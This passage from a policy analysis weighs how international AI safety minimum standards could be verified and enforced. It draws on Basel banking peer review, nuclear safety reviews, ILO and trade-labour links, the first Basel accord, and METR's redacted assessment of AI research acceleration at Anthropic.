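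Retaliation may matter more than losing a case at the WTO. The organization's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, and governments have since blocked rulings by appealing to it. A large host state that objected to a ban could impose tariffs in response long before a ruling.

### What enforcement needs, and what exists in December 2026

| Requirement | State of things |
|---|---|
| A common written floor | Overlapping national and state laws, but no international text |
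| A body that certifies states | None |
| Legal power to keep a model off the market | The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers. In the United States, a draft bill would let the government stop a release |
| Testers whom other states trust | Several government institutes, which mostly depend on developers' cooperation |
| Chip exports that depend on certification | Export controls exist but mainly target rivals, and smugglers evade them |
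| Checks on cloud customers | Each company has billing records, but there is no shared international register |
| A registry of chips | Researchers can trace most chips to an owner, but there is no official worldwide registry |
| Inspection of known data centres | Some methods are ready and others unfinished. No international inspectorate exists |
| Detection of hidden data centres | Satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 chips, unless someone conceals them |
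| Control of open weights and internal use | EU and Californian rules cover some internal use. Nobody can recall published weights |
| A backstop order with deadlines | None |
| Permission under trade law | Exceptions exist, but nobody has tested them on an AI safety ban |

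## Checking compliance by peer review

Minimum standards rely on each government to supervise its own AI developers, so other governments need a way to check that it does. A port can detain an unsafe ship and an aviation authority can freeze an airline's routes, but the Basel Committee cannot force a member to follow its standards on bank capital. Instead, officials from other countries compare the member's rules with the agreed text and grade them, and the committee publishes the result.

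A low grade can still hurt a country, because investors may trust its banks less and critics at home can quote an authoritative document. Its negotiators also lose standing when they ask other countries to comply. "Compliance is influence", as a senior policymaker put it in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

### How the Basel Committee grades its members

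The Basel Committee set up its peer review programme in 2012. The *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process that takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. A team of officials from other members, usually a leader and four to six others, then goes through its rules line by line. One assessor flags everything that is not clearly compliant, and a second removes the differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team then estimates how much the remaining gaps change the capital ratios of a sample of banks, which together normally hold at least 60 per cent of the relevant banking assets.

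A separate team of three or four reviewers checks whether the proposed grades fit the findings. The country or either team can take a dispute to a Peer Review Board made up of the committee's senior officials. The full committee then approves the report by consensus and records any minority view in a footnote. The country under review may comment and have its response published by the committee, but it has no part in the decision.

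Two of the handbook's rules would suit an AI floor. First, national rules stricter than the standard count as compliant, but they cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. A country that required demanding weapons tests of AI models could not use them to excuse a missing duty to report stolen model weights. Second, a country can correct its rules during the review, and the team takes into account any corrections finalised before a cut-off date. This gives officials a reason to fix problems before a grade is published.

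The programme's main weakness is that assessors check whether rules comply, but not whether banks follow them. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank look at supervision in a separate programme. A review of rules alone would have missed Ireland's lenient enforcement of data protection law, and it would miss an AI regulator that approved every safety framework it received.

### What the 2014 grades changed

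The committee published its reports on the European Union and the United States on the same day in December 2014. Each covered 14 components of the capital rules.

| Grade | Effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | Limited | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | Significant | 1 | 2 |
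| Non-compliant | Severe | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall grade** | | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

One component did not apply in the United States. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer, though the new name also sounds milder.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2014) found the EU's rules on banks' internal models to be materially non-compliant, mainly because of how they treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments. It found the EU's rules on counterparty credit risk (the risk that the other party to a contract fails to pay) to be non-compliant because they exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge that the Basel standard required.

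The two American failures concerned securitisation, which turns bundles of loans into tradable securities, and the standard method for measuring market risk. Bruegel traces both to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which barred regulators from referring to credit ratings in their rules.

A Canadian official led the team assessing the EU, and a Swiss official led the team assessing the United States. Five of the other seven members of the US team came from EU institutions or member states. The team still gave the United States a better grade than the EU received, which is some evidence that officials can review a rival fairly. The assessors could also be persuaded. A preliminary report in 2012 graded the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant, but by 2014 the grade for that component had risen to largely compliant. Bruegel believes that EU negotiators had convinced the team that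 the effect was smaller than it first appeared.

The European Commission replied that all 20 banks in the sample held more capital than the required minimum, according to A&O Shearman's *The Basel Committee Assesses The EU Implementation Of The Basel Capital Framework* (2014). Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier and said the Basel Committee worked "without legitimacy and without any transparency".

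The grades did little to change the rules that reviewers had faulted. The EU kept its derivatives exemption, and in 2019 its legislators extended the discount on small-business loans to larger loans. It adopted the later Basel reforms, including the output floor, from 2025, but with long transitional reliefs. The US Congress left the ban on credit ratings in place. In 2023, American regulators proposed capital rules that would have replaced the old method for market risk, but banks campaigned against them and the regulators did not adopt that version.

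By contrast, the seven other members that the committee had reviewed by then, including China, Japan and Switzerland, were all compliant, and several had corrected their rules during the review. Peer review therefore seems to work better on oversights, which officials can fix themselves, than on exceptions that legislators made deliberately. A government that weakened an AI safety rule to keep a developer from leaving would be making a deliberate exception.

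Adoption has also been slow. Members agreed to apply the final Basel III reforms from January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by the end of September 2026, three quarters of members had published all the rules and 47 per cent had put them all into effect. The output floor was in force in about 85 per cent of members. The new market-risk standard was furthest behind, in force in more than 40 per cent. These figures leave out Russia, which has not updated its status since 2021. Even so, most members have adopted demanding rules that nobody could force on them, and the committee expects adoption to be nearly complete by mid-2027.

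### Two kinds of review in nuclear power

Governments and nuclear companies each have their own system of peer review for nuclear safety. Governments use the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, after the Chernobyl disaster showed that one country's reactor could contaminate many others. Every three years, each member state writes a report on how it meets the convention's general safety duties. Other members send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The discussions are confidential, and a poor report or an evasive answer carries no penalty.

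The reviewers rely mainly on each government's report on itself. Japan had taken part in four of these meetings before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry later blamed the accident on collusion between the regulator, the government and the plant's owner. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require existing plants to pursue the same safety objectives as new ones. In 2015 the members instead adopted a non-binding declaration.

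American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, interviews them and inspects equipment, then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential, which makes it easier for engineers to admit mistakes. But it tells the heads of the operating companies how their plants compare, so a chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face the others.

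The operators' mutual insurer adds financial pressure by taking INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. American law also makes operators share the cost of a serious accident. If an accident caused $10 billion of damage, the plant's own liability insurance would cover the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors would share the remaining $9.5 billion, or about $100 million per reactor. The law caps each reactor's contribution at about $158 million and spreads the payments over several years. The operators, whom the political scientist Joseph Rees called "hostages of each other", therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants, and they also fear that another accident would turn the public against them all.

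INPO also benefits from having a regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown it took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The threat of disgrace among peers apparently became much stronger once the regulator had closed the plant.

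Many specialists think INPO has done more for safety than the convention. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. But regulators tightened their rules in the same period, and operators earned more by keeping reactors running, so the decline was not all due to INPO. INPO's secrecy also makes its contribution hard for outsiders to measure.

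The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after Chernobyl, carries out similar confidential reviews worldwide. It has less leverage than INPO because its members do not share one insurer or liability scheme. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member, and after the accident there WANO made its reviews more frequent, with at least one every four years.

AI developers could copy INPO's site visits more easily than the openness among its member companies. Most American electricity companies served separate territories when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing a neighbour's engineers around. OpenAI could hardly let engineers from Google, a competitor, inspect its training methods, so the reviewers would have to come from outside the industry.

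Shared liability might still be worth copying. If a law made the leading developers jointly pay for damage from a catastrophe above a certain amount, each would have a reason to demand good security from the others. But insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and the pool would need a cap that its smallest member could afford. Sharing liability could also tempt members to keep quiet about one another's failures, so the law would also have to require them to report incidents to the regulator.

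### Who could review AI regulators and developers

The government institutes that test frontier models are the obvious candidates to review AI regulators. They formed an international network in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have jointly tested the same models to compare their methods. But they have no mandate to grade one another's governments, and most cannot compel a developer to cooperate.

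Fort compares three groups of countries that could write AI standards through such institutes, and similar trade-offs would apply to peer reviews. She expects a group of like-minded countries to act quickly and have strong expertise but little legitimacy elsewhere. A globally inclusive body would have legitimacy but be slow and lack expertise. A group built around the United States and China would have strong expertise and fall between the other two on speed and legitimacy. This last group is probably the best starting point for a minimum standard that needs both countries, but Chinese and American officials would be the least willing to show each other their developers' secrets.

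Institutes are better suited to reviewing regulators than to reviewing each other's companies, because reviewers need a developer's technical secrets to judge it. A visiting team could judge a regulator by reading its rules, its inspection files and a sample of its decisions, with technical secrets removed.

Independent evaluators can sometimes see safety information that AI companies do not publish. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to staff from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic adds that evaluators should not hold shares in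 the company or depend on it financially. But they still need its permission for access, and a company that disliked a report could decline to invite them back.

A third possibility is a new international body, such as the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose. It could employ permanent inspectors, whose careers would not depend on any one government or company. Creating it would take years, though, and it would need the same access that developers now grant or withhold as they please.

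### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's first assessment under the new arrangement is the best test so far of what deep access can achieve. It examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which matters to other governments because faster progress leaves them less time to prepare. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

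METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. One important measure that remains public, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so an outsider with only this measure could conclude that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled.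 METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations.

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. There is a good safety reason for this, since competitors who learned from a report how to automate their research could make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding the same information, and readers cannot tell which redactions were needed for safety.

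The access was still worth having, because it revealed a discrepancy that nobody could have found from the public document alone. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

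Comparison with an earlier review suggests that companies redact more when they give evaluators more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. METR had far more access in the later assessment, and much less of the key evidence reached the public. A rule that only counted redactions would reward companies for showing evaluators little.

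In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much evidence as possible. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Her strongest argument is that outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one if both publish only a verdict. Publication also lets developers copy safety methods whose details they rarely share privately. She doubts that evaluators can yet verify much, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. That objection applies more to judgements of risk than to duties such as reporting a theft within 72 hours, which an evaluator can check against records.

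Other readers could still review material that is withheld from the public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. This would inform the American government but not other governments, which have more reason to doubt an American company.

### Reviewers, publication and the consequences of a bad grade

International minimum standards for AI need separate reviews of regulators and developers. For regulators, the Basel model of peer review works if the review team also examines a sample of the regulator's actual decisions. A state without a frontier developer could supply the team's leader. For developers, the regulator should choose the evaluator and collect the fee from the company, so that a critical report does not put the evaluator's next contract at risk. The law should guarantee the evaluator's access.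 Reviews also have to be quicker than in banking, where the Basel Committee does not expect to publish its assessments of EU and American rules on risk-weighted assets until 2029. A short annual review would be more useful for AI than a thorough one every few years.

The public should get the grade, the reasons for it and a description of every important redaction. At a minimum, reviewers should have the right, as METR does, to disclose whether their findings depended on redacted evidence. The host regulator should receive the full report. A few experts from other participating states, with security clearance and no ties to a competitor, could read it on the regulator's premises without taking copies, then tell their governments whether the evidence supported the grade. A company could propose redactions, but the regulator should decide on them and review them after a year, since many technical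 secrets lose their value quickly. If the regulator favoured the company, the foreign experts would at least know what the regulator had withheld from the public.

The Basel Committee will automatically grade a member non-compliant if it has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by January 2028, and the grade will stand until it does. An AI floor could use the same default for a state that missed its deadline or refused a review. For other failures, the state could get 90 days to fix the problem. If it did not, participating states would stop accepting its regulator's test results and require their own tests before its developers' new models could enter their markets. The state would lose the main practical benefit of the floor, and its developers would have a reason to press for better supervision.

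Attaching a penalty would make the reviews harder to conduct. Basel's assessors could give the EU a low grade partly because it had no automatic consequences. If a grade could delay a product worth billions, governments would lobby the reviewers and threaten to retaliate, as they have over money-laundering lists. If grades required consensus, a state's allies could block a low one, so approval should instead require a majority of the other participating states. The participants could also publish one full round of grades before any penalties applied, so that they could correct a faulty method before it led to wrongful penalties.

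## Tying standards to trade: the labour precedent

If a failing grade closed foreign markets to a state's AI models, trade would depend on safety regulation. Governments have argued for decades over whether to make trade depend on workers' rights. The International Labour Organization (ILO) was founded in 1919, partly to stop countries from competing through bad working conditions. Its constitution describes a country's failure to adopt humane working conditions as "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs.

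### Why the ILO relies on persuasion

Governments, employers and unions negotiate the ILO's conventions, but a convention binds only the states that ratify it. A government can ratify the conventions it already follows and ignore the rest. The United States has ratified two of the ten that the ILO considers fundamental. Neither the United States nor China has ratified the two that protect the right to form unions and bargain collectively. In 1998 ILO members accepted a general duty to respect basic labour rights, regardless of which conventions they had ratified, but there is no penalty for breaching it.

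States report periodically to the ILO on how they apply the conventions they have ratified. A committee of experts assesses the reports, and a committee of governments, employers and unions then examines them. In serious cases the ILO can set up a commission of inquiry. If the state ignores the commission, article 33 of its constitution allows the ILO to recommend further action, but other states decide whether to take any. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) cites the legal scholar Brian Langille's view that the system amounts to moral persuasion and, at most, public shaming.

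In the ILO's original constitution, the founders let a commission of inquiry name economic penalties for other states to impose. The ILO never used this power, and in 1946 members replaced it with the vaguer article 33.

The ILO has used article 33 three times. The first case was Myanmar in 2000, after an inquiry found widespread and systematic forced labour there. Russia, China, Malaysia and India voted against the measures, according to IndustriALL (2000), a trade union federation. Myanmar's rulers admitted an ILO officer two years later, and the ILO lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013. By then the country was opening up politically and several governments had imposed their own sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the ILO achieved.

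The second case was Belarus in 2023, when the vote was 301 to 54 with 108 abstentions, according to Salidarnast's *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* (2023). The third was Myanmar again, in 2025, after a military coup. Nine months later, the European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) accused the military of "continued and deliberate non-compliance", though it welcomed the release of twelve trade unionists and labour activists.

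Menashe sees a more hopeful pattern outside the ILO's own procedures. Trade agreements, company codes and courts increasingly rely on ILO conventions, so others penalise breaches of the standards the ILO sets. Minimum standards for AI could be enforced in the same way. Menashe also discusses the risk that each enforcer will interpret the standards to suit itself.

### The social clause

In 1994, as governments were concluding the agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States and France pressed for a "social clause" in its rules. The clause would have let members restrict imports from a country that violated core labour standards, such as the bans on forced labour and child labour.

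In their Singapore declaration of December 1996, trade ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards but named the ILO, which could not impose penalties, as the body responsible for them (WTO 1996). They also rejected the use of labour standards for protectionism and stated that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. Elliott, in *The ILO and Enforcement of Core Labor Standards*, observed that the ILO, long ignored and belittled, had suddenly become popular with people who wanted to keep labour out of trade agreements.

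Delegates left Singapore disagreeing about what they had decided, as Khor reported at the time in *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin*. The United States later proposed a WTO working group on labour, which developing countries feared would lead to sanctions. During the next major conference, in Seattle in 1999, President Clinton confirmed their fear by telling a local newspaper that he eventually wanted sanctions. The conference collapsed without a declaration, partly because of labour, but also because governments were deadlocked over farm subsidies and many poorer countries complained of being excluded from the important meetings. In 2001 ministers reaffirmed the Singapore text, and the social clause has not come close to adoption since.

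### The objections of developing countries

Many developing countries thought the clause was disguised protectionism. American unions, whose members were losing jobs to imports, were among its strongest supporters. One reply was to restrict the penalties. Elliott's *A Better Way Forward on Trade and Labor Standards* would limit them to egregious violations with a clear link to trade, and add money and technical help. Another was to let the ILO decide who had broken the rules, but the Brookings policy brief *Trade Agreements and Labor Standards* argues that this could work only for simple cases in "small, passive states".

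American tariffs have since strengthened the objection. In July 2026 the United States imposed tariffs on 60 economies for failing to ban imports made with forced labour or to enforce such a ban. The Office of the US Trade Representative, or USTR (2026), set the rate at 12.5 per cent for most of these economies, but at 10 per cent for most of those that had adopted or promised a ban. On $100 million of covered exports, a country without a ban therefore pays $12.5 million, and passing one saves it only $2.5 million.

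These tariffs replaced a temporary global tariff that was about to expire, after the Supreme Court had struck down an earlier set. DW's *Why Trump's 'forced labor' tariffs leave the world puzzled* (2026) quotes the economist Brad Setser complaining that the United States was using real concerns about China to justify tariffs on most of the world. *Trump used foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (Murray, 2026) reports that small businesses have challenged the tariffs in the US trade court. The pressure did change some laws. USTR reports that ten trading partners agreed to bans in trade deals and that others enacted them in response to its investigations. But countries that comply still pay four-fifths of the penalty, which gives them good reason to doubt the motive.

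Developing countries also feared losing their cost advantage. Supporters replied that core rights set no minimum wage. A paper from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, argues that basic standards would prevent extreme exploitation without ending that advantage. An OECD study in 1996 found no evidence that countries with weak core rights exported more successfully than others. That finding helps answer the developing countries' fear, but it also weakens the case for the clause, because if abusing workers brings no trade advantage, there is less of a race to the bottom for minimum standards to stop. The fear still had some basis, since freer unions would probably raise some wages.

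The third complaint was about who wrote and applied the rules. Developing countries have votes in the ILO, but the force of a trade penalty would have depended on market power, which they lacked. A small country could hardly pressure the United States by threatening to restrict imports of American goods. The United States would also have been enforcing rights whose conventions it had not ratified. Equal legal duties could have answered part of this complaint, but they would not have removed the difference in power.

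### Intellectual property and the price of membership

Rich countries had already tied minimum standards for intellectual property to trade. The TRIPS agreement, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, requires members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks. Patents, for example, must last at least 20 years from application, and members may give stronger protection. If a state falls short, another member can bring a case and eventually win permission to restrict trade with that state. India lost such a case over medicine patents in 1997 and changed its law in 1999.

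Many developing countries had opposed TRIPS because they imported most of their patented technology and expected to pay more for it, especially for medicines. But governments had to accept the WTO agreements as a package. The package promised to phase out textile quotas and open farm markets, and it gave most developing countries at least five years to apply TRIPS. Countries could hardly refuse it, because the United States and the European Community withdrew from the previous trade agreement and would have had no obligations under that agreement to a country that stayed out.

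By the time ministers met in Singapore, developing countries already had those benefits. A social clause would have put them at risk and offered little in return. Because the WTO works by consensus, opponents of the clause could block it. A minimum standard for AI would face the same problem if it threatened trade that states already enjoyed. Negotiators would do better to tie the standard to a benefit they have not yet granted.

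TRIPS is a poor model of fairness, however. Importing countries left many of the most valuable textile quotas in place until the last day of the ten-year phase-out. Disputes over the price of HIV drugs forced WTO members to clarify in 2001 that governments could override patents to protect public health. States may keep such a bargain, even if they resent it, because leaving is ruinous.

### Seafarers, garment workers and Mexican factories

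The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, the ILO's most enforceable treaty, replaced 37 older conventions with one set of minimum conditions for seafarers, including at least ten hours of rest a day, regular pay, medical care and a paid journey home. More than 100 states have ratified it, and port inspectors enforce it even on ships whose flag state never joined. Responsible shipowners had reason to support this because it stopped rivals from saving money by underpaying or overworking their crews.

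Detention works less well against an owner who has run out of money. Owners abandoned more than 300 ships in 2024, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation, often leaving crews unpaid. The convention has required insurance against this since 2017, but the insurance only has to cover four months of wages. AI regulators could face a similar problem with a small developer that causes great damage and then goes bankrupt.

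Cambodia's 1999 textile agreement with the United States rewarded compliance with labour standards. American quotas limited how many garments Cambodia could sell, and the agreement allowed an increase of up to 14 per cent a year if working conditions in Cambodian factories substantially met the required standards. ILO monitors visited the factories and published what they found. The quota applied to the whole country, so one abusive factory could reduce everyone's sales. The government therefore required factories to admit the monitors if they wanted a share of the quota. Employment in the industry roughly tripled between 1998 and 2004, though cheap labour and American demand also contributed to the growth. Working conditions improved too.

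The reward ended in 2005, when textile quotas were abolished worldwide, as rich countries had promised in the WTO package. A reward can bring in a reluctant state, but it stops being an incentive once every state receives it. Monitoring continued because foreign brands valued it, but the programme stopped naming individual factories that broke the rules for several years. In 2020 the European Union withdrew some of Cambodia's trade preferences over violations of labour and political rights.

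The most developed recent example is the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA). Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) describes its process for handling complaints about individual factories. Anyone can complain that a Mexican factory denies its workers the right to organise, and an American committee has 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to investigate, which takes up to 45 days, and the two governments then try to agree on a remedy. If they can't, a panel of labour experts decides.

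Meanwhile, the United States can suspend the final settlement of customs duties on the factory's goods, so importers do not know what they will owe. A factory that violates the rules can lose its tariff advantages or have to pay penalties, and after repeated violations its goods can be barred from the American market. According to *Labor* (2026), a record of the cases by the trade association ICPA, Alimentos Grole in Sonora reinstated nine workers with back pay and disbanded a labour committee aligned with management before American customs treatment of its goods returned to normal in October 2026.

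An earlier agreement with Central America shows why the design matters. American and Guatemalan unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws. Nine years later a panel rejected the case because it found that the failures had not affected trade in the way the agreement required. The USMCA's factory procedure, by contrast, has deadlines and depends mainly on whether a particular employer denied workers their rights.

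American officials estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025. That is less than 1 per cent of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers, although other employers may have behaved better because they feared a complaint. By August 2025, 11 of the 32 concluded cases had produced a new union, a new or revised collective agreement, or both. One company closed its factory instead of bargaining. The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of concluded cases led to the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but most cases begun since 2023 had not brought new union representation or a new agreement.

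The procedure is also lopsided. It covers American and Canadian workplaces only if a labour board order already applies to them, and every case so far has concerned Mexico. Mexico accepted this to keep its access to the American market, but in July 2026 the United States declined to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The agreement remains in force with annual reviews, which makes that access less certain.

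### Why some links held

| Arrangement | What a reluctant state gained | Where the penalty fell | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO social clause | Little or nothing new | The country's exporters | Never adopted |
| TRIPS | WTO membership and promised access for textiles and farm goods | The country's exporters | Higher costs for technology importers |
| Maritime Labour Convention | Protection from cheaper, abusive competitors | The ship | Insolvent owners |
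| US–Cambodia agreement | A larger export quota | The whole garment industry | The reward ended in 2005 |
| USMCA procedure | Continued access to the American market | The factory | Few workers reached, and almost all the duties are Mexico's |

Each arrangement that took effect gave reluctant states a practical reason to accept it. The benefit did not have to be generous, and for TRIPS and the USMCA the reason to accept depended heavily on fear of exclusion. The social clause offered its opponents no benefit they did not already have.

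Penalties on a ship or factory also cause less political trouble than penalties on a country. They fall on the company that broke the rule and spare its competitors, who may even support enforcement. But they work only if inspectors can establish the facts quickly. A Dutch inspector can see whether a crew has decent food, whereas the panel in the Guatemalan case had to decide whether a government's failures had affected trade. Compliance with the AI floor should likewise depend on whether a developer ran a test or reported a theft, not on whether skipping the test gave it a commercial advantage.

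### Who would see an AI floor as a barrier

States that hope to attract developers or data centres with light rules would have less to offer them. States with companies close to the frontier might suspect that the tests were meant to protect the leaders. China has the strongest grounds for suspicion because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety. If access to chips depended on safety certification, it would be hard to convince Chinese officials that safety was the reason.

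Countries that only use AI worry instead that a delay in releasing a model, or a refusal to release its weights, could deprive their schools and clinics of a cheap tool. They would suffer this loss even if none of their own companies had to take a test.

Because the floor is narrow in scope, it largely avoids the objection about cost advantage. A social clause could have affected millions of garment workers, whose low wages were their countries' main attraction for buyers. But most developing countries have no frontier AI developers whose costs a floor could raise.

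But concentration strengthens the complaint about unequal power. The governments and companies with the most expertise would write the tests, and other countries would have to accept them. A new developer in India or Brazil might later have to meet requirements designed around the budgets of American companies. To reduce this risk, states without frontier developers should have votes on the threshold and on changes to the tests, and a public institute should test a new entrant's first model at little or no charge. Applying the same tests to domestic and foreign models, as trade law would probably require anyway, would also help answer the accusation of protectionism.

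### What to offer in return

Access to models would be the quickest benefit to deliver. Host states could guarantee participating countries notice before any loss of commercial access, and could subsidise use in hospitals and public services. They could also help participants' banks and power companies find security flaws before attackers use a new model to find them. Serving another customer costs far less than training a model, but the recipient would depend on a foreign company and its government. A treaty guarantee would therefore be worth more than a company's promise.

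Chips would be a reward that a country could keep. Exporting states could copy the Cambodian agreement by allowing a country a basic number of chips each year and more after a good review. With a basic allowance of 20,000 chips, a 14 per cent bonus would add 2,800. The allowance would have to come with inspections, because 20,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples could train a model above the threshold in 145 days. Yearly deliveries would preserve the incentive better than one large shipment, since exporters cannot easily take chips back. The reward would lose its value if exporters later sold chips freely to everyone, as Cambodia's bonus did when the quotas ended.

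Training for regulators and engineers is cheaper and less risky. A country could send staff to an established testing institute, then have them check models in its own languages and public services. Companies might hire some of these staff away, so the offer should include money for salaries at home. Training alone would probably not persuade a government that expected to win a large data centre by staying out.

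Host states should share urgent warnings about stolen model weights or dangerous failures with all states, because withholding them from a non-participant could leave its hospitals open to an attack that then spreads to participating states. For leverage, they should reserve the chips, discounts and training places for governments that apply the minimum standards.

These offers could win over many smaller states but would do little to persuade the United States or China, which already have their own models, chips and testers.

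## Getting the largest powers in, or managing without them

The United States and China host most of the companies that minimum standards would bind, and neither needs the chips, discounts or training that might win over a smaller state. Earlier regimes have handled powerful states in different ways. Regulators in two financial centres agreed on a bank capital rule, then pressed everyone else to adopt it. Tax negotiators excused the United States from much of the global minimum tax to preserve the rest of it. The United Nations includes every state in negotiations from the start, and its secretary-general wants to do the same for AI.

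### Two countries and the first Basel accord

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could no longer pay its foreign debts. The largest American banks had lent more to developing countries than they held in capital, so a wave of defaults could have ruined them. The next year Congress gave the International Monetary Fund more money to help the debtor countries. Many voters saw this as a rescue for the banks, so Congress also told regulators to set minimum capital levels and to seek similar ones abroad.

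American banks objected that stricter rules at home would send business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which held less capital and were winning a growing share of international lending. The Basel Committee could not resolve this because its members disagreed about what counted as capital. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England stopped waiting for the committee, and in January 1987 American and British regulators published a joint proposal. Foreign banks faced the possibility that the two countries would apply its rules to any bank that wanted to do business in New York or London.

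Japanese banks could not do without either city. Japan came to terms within months, and in July 1988 the committee's members adopted the first Basel accord, with a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent that banks had to meet by the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let banks count as capital 45 per cent of the gains on shares they still held. When Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989, much of this capital disappeared.

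Political scientists disagree about why the accord came about. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma*, emphasises regulators' shared interest in stability. They wanted safer banks but feared handicapping their own, and the debt crisis convinced them that a collapse in one country could spread to the others. On this view, American and British pressure sped up agreement among officials who already had much the same aim. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who resented the rescue without putting American banks at a disadvantage. An international rule let them do both by shifting some of the cost to foreign banks. Japan would have preferred no agreement, but the threat to its banks' market access took that option away.

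The deadlock before 1987 fits the second account better, since regulators who agreed on the aim would have needed a threat less. But the accord did little to handicap Japanese banks, if that was its purpose. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, found that their shareholders gained as the accord took shape. Both motives probably played a part, and the concession Japan won shows that even a threatened state could bargain.

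On either account, the founders controlled something that others needed. The closest equivalent in AI is the American market and American chips. If Washington made a few safety tests a condition of selling in the United States, as Hassabis proposes, most foreign developers would have to comply whatever their own governments thought. Europe, Japan and Canada could not put the same pressure on the United States. A small club could therefore spread minimum standards quickly, but probably only if one of the largest powers helped found it.

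### The American exemption from the minimum tax

The United States was one of the strongest backers of the global minimum tax before turning against it. Congress drafted retaliatory taxes on countries that applied the residual rule, which lets third states collect the top-up tax when no other state has. In June 2025 the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American corporate groups, and Congress dropped the retaliatory taxes. The much larger group of countries that negotiates the minimum tax turned this deal into detailed rules on 5 January 2026.

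Groups with an American parent can now opt out of both the parent-state rule and the residual rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. They still owe the domestic top-up tax in any host state that has one. The exemption is not retroactive, and EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026) notes that American groups remain fully subject to the rules for 2024 and 2025.

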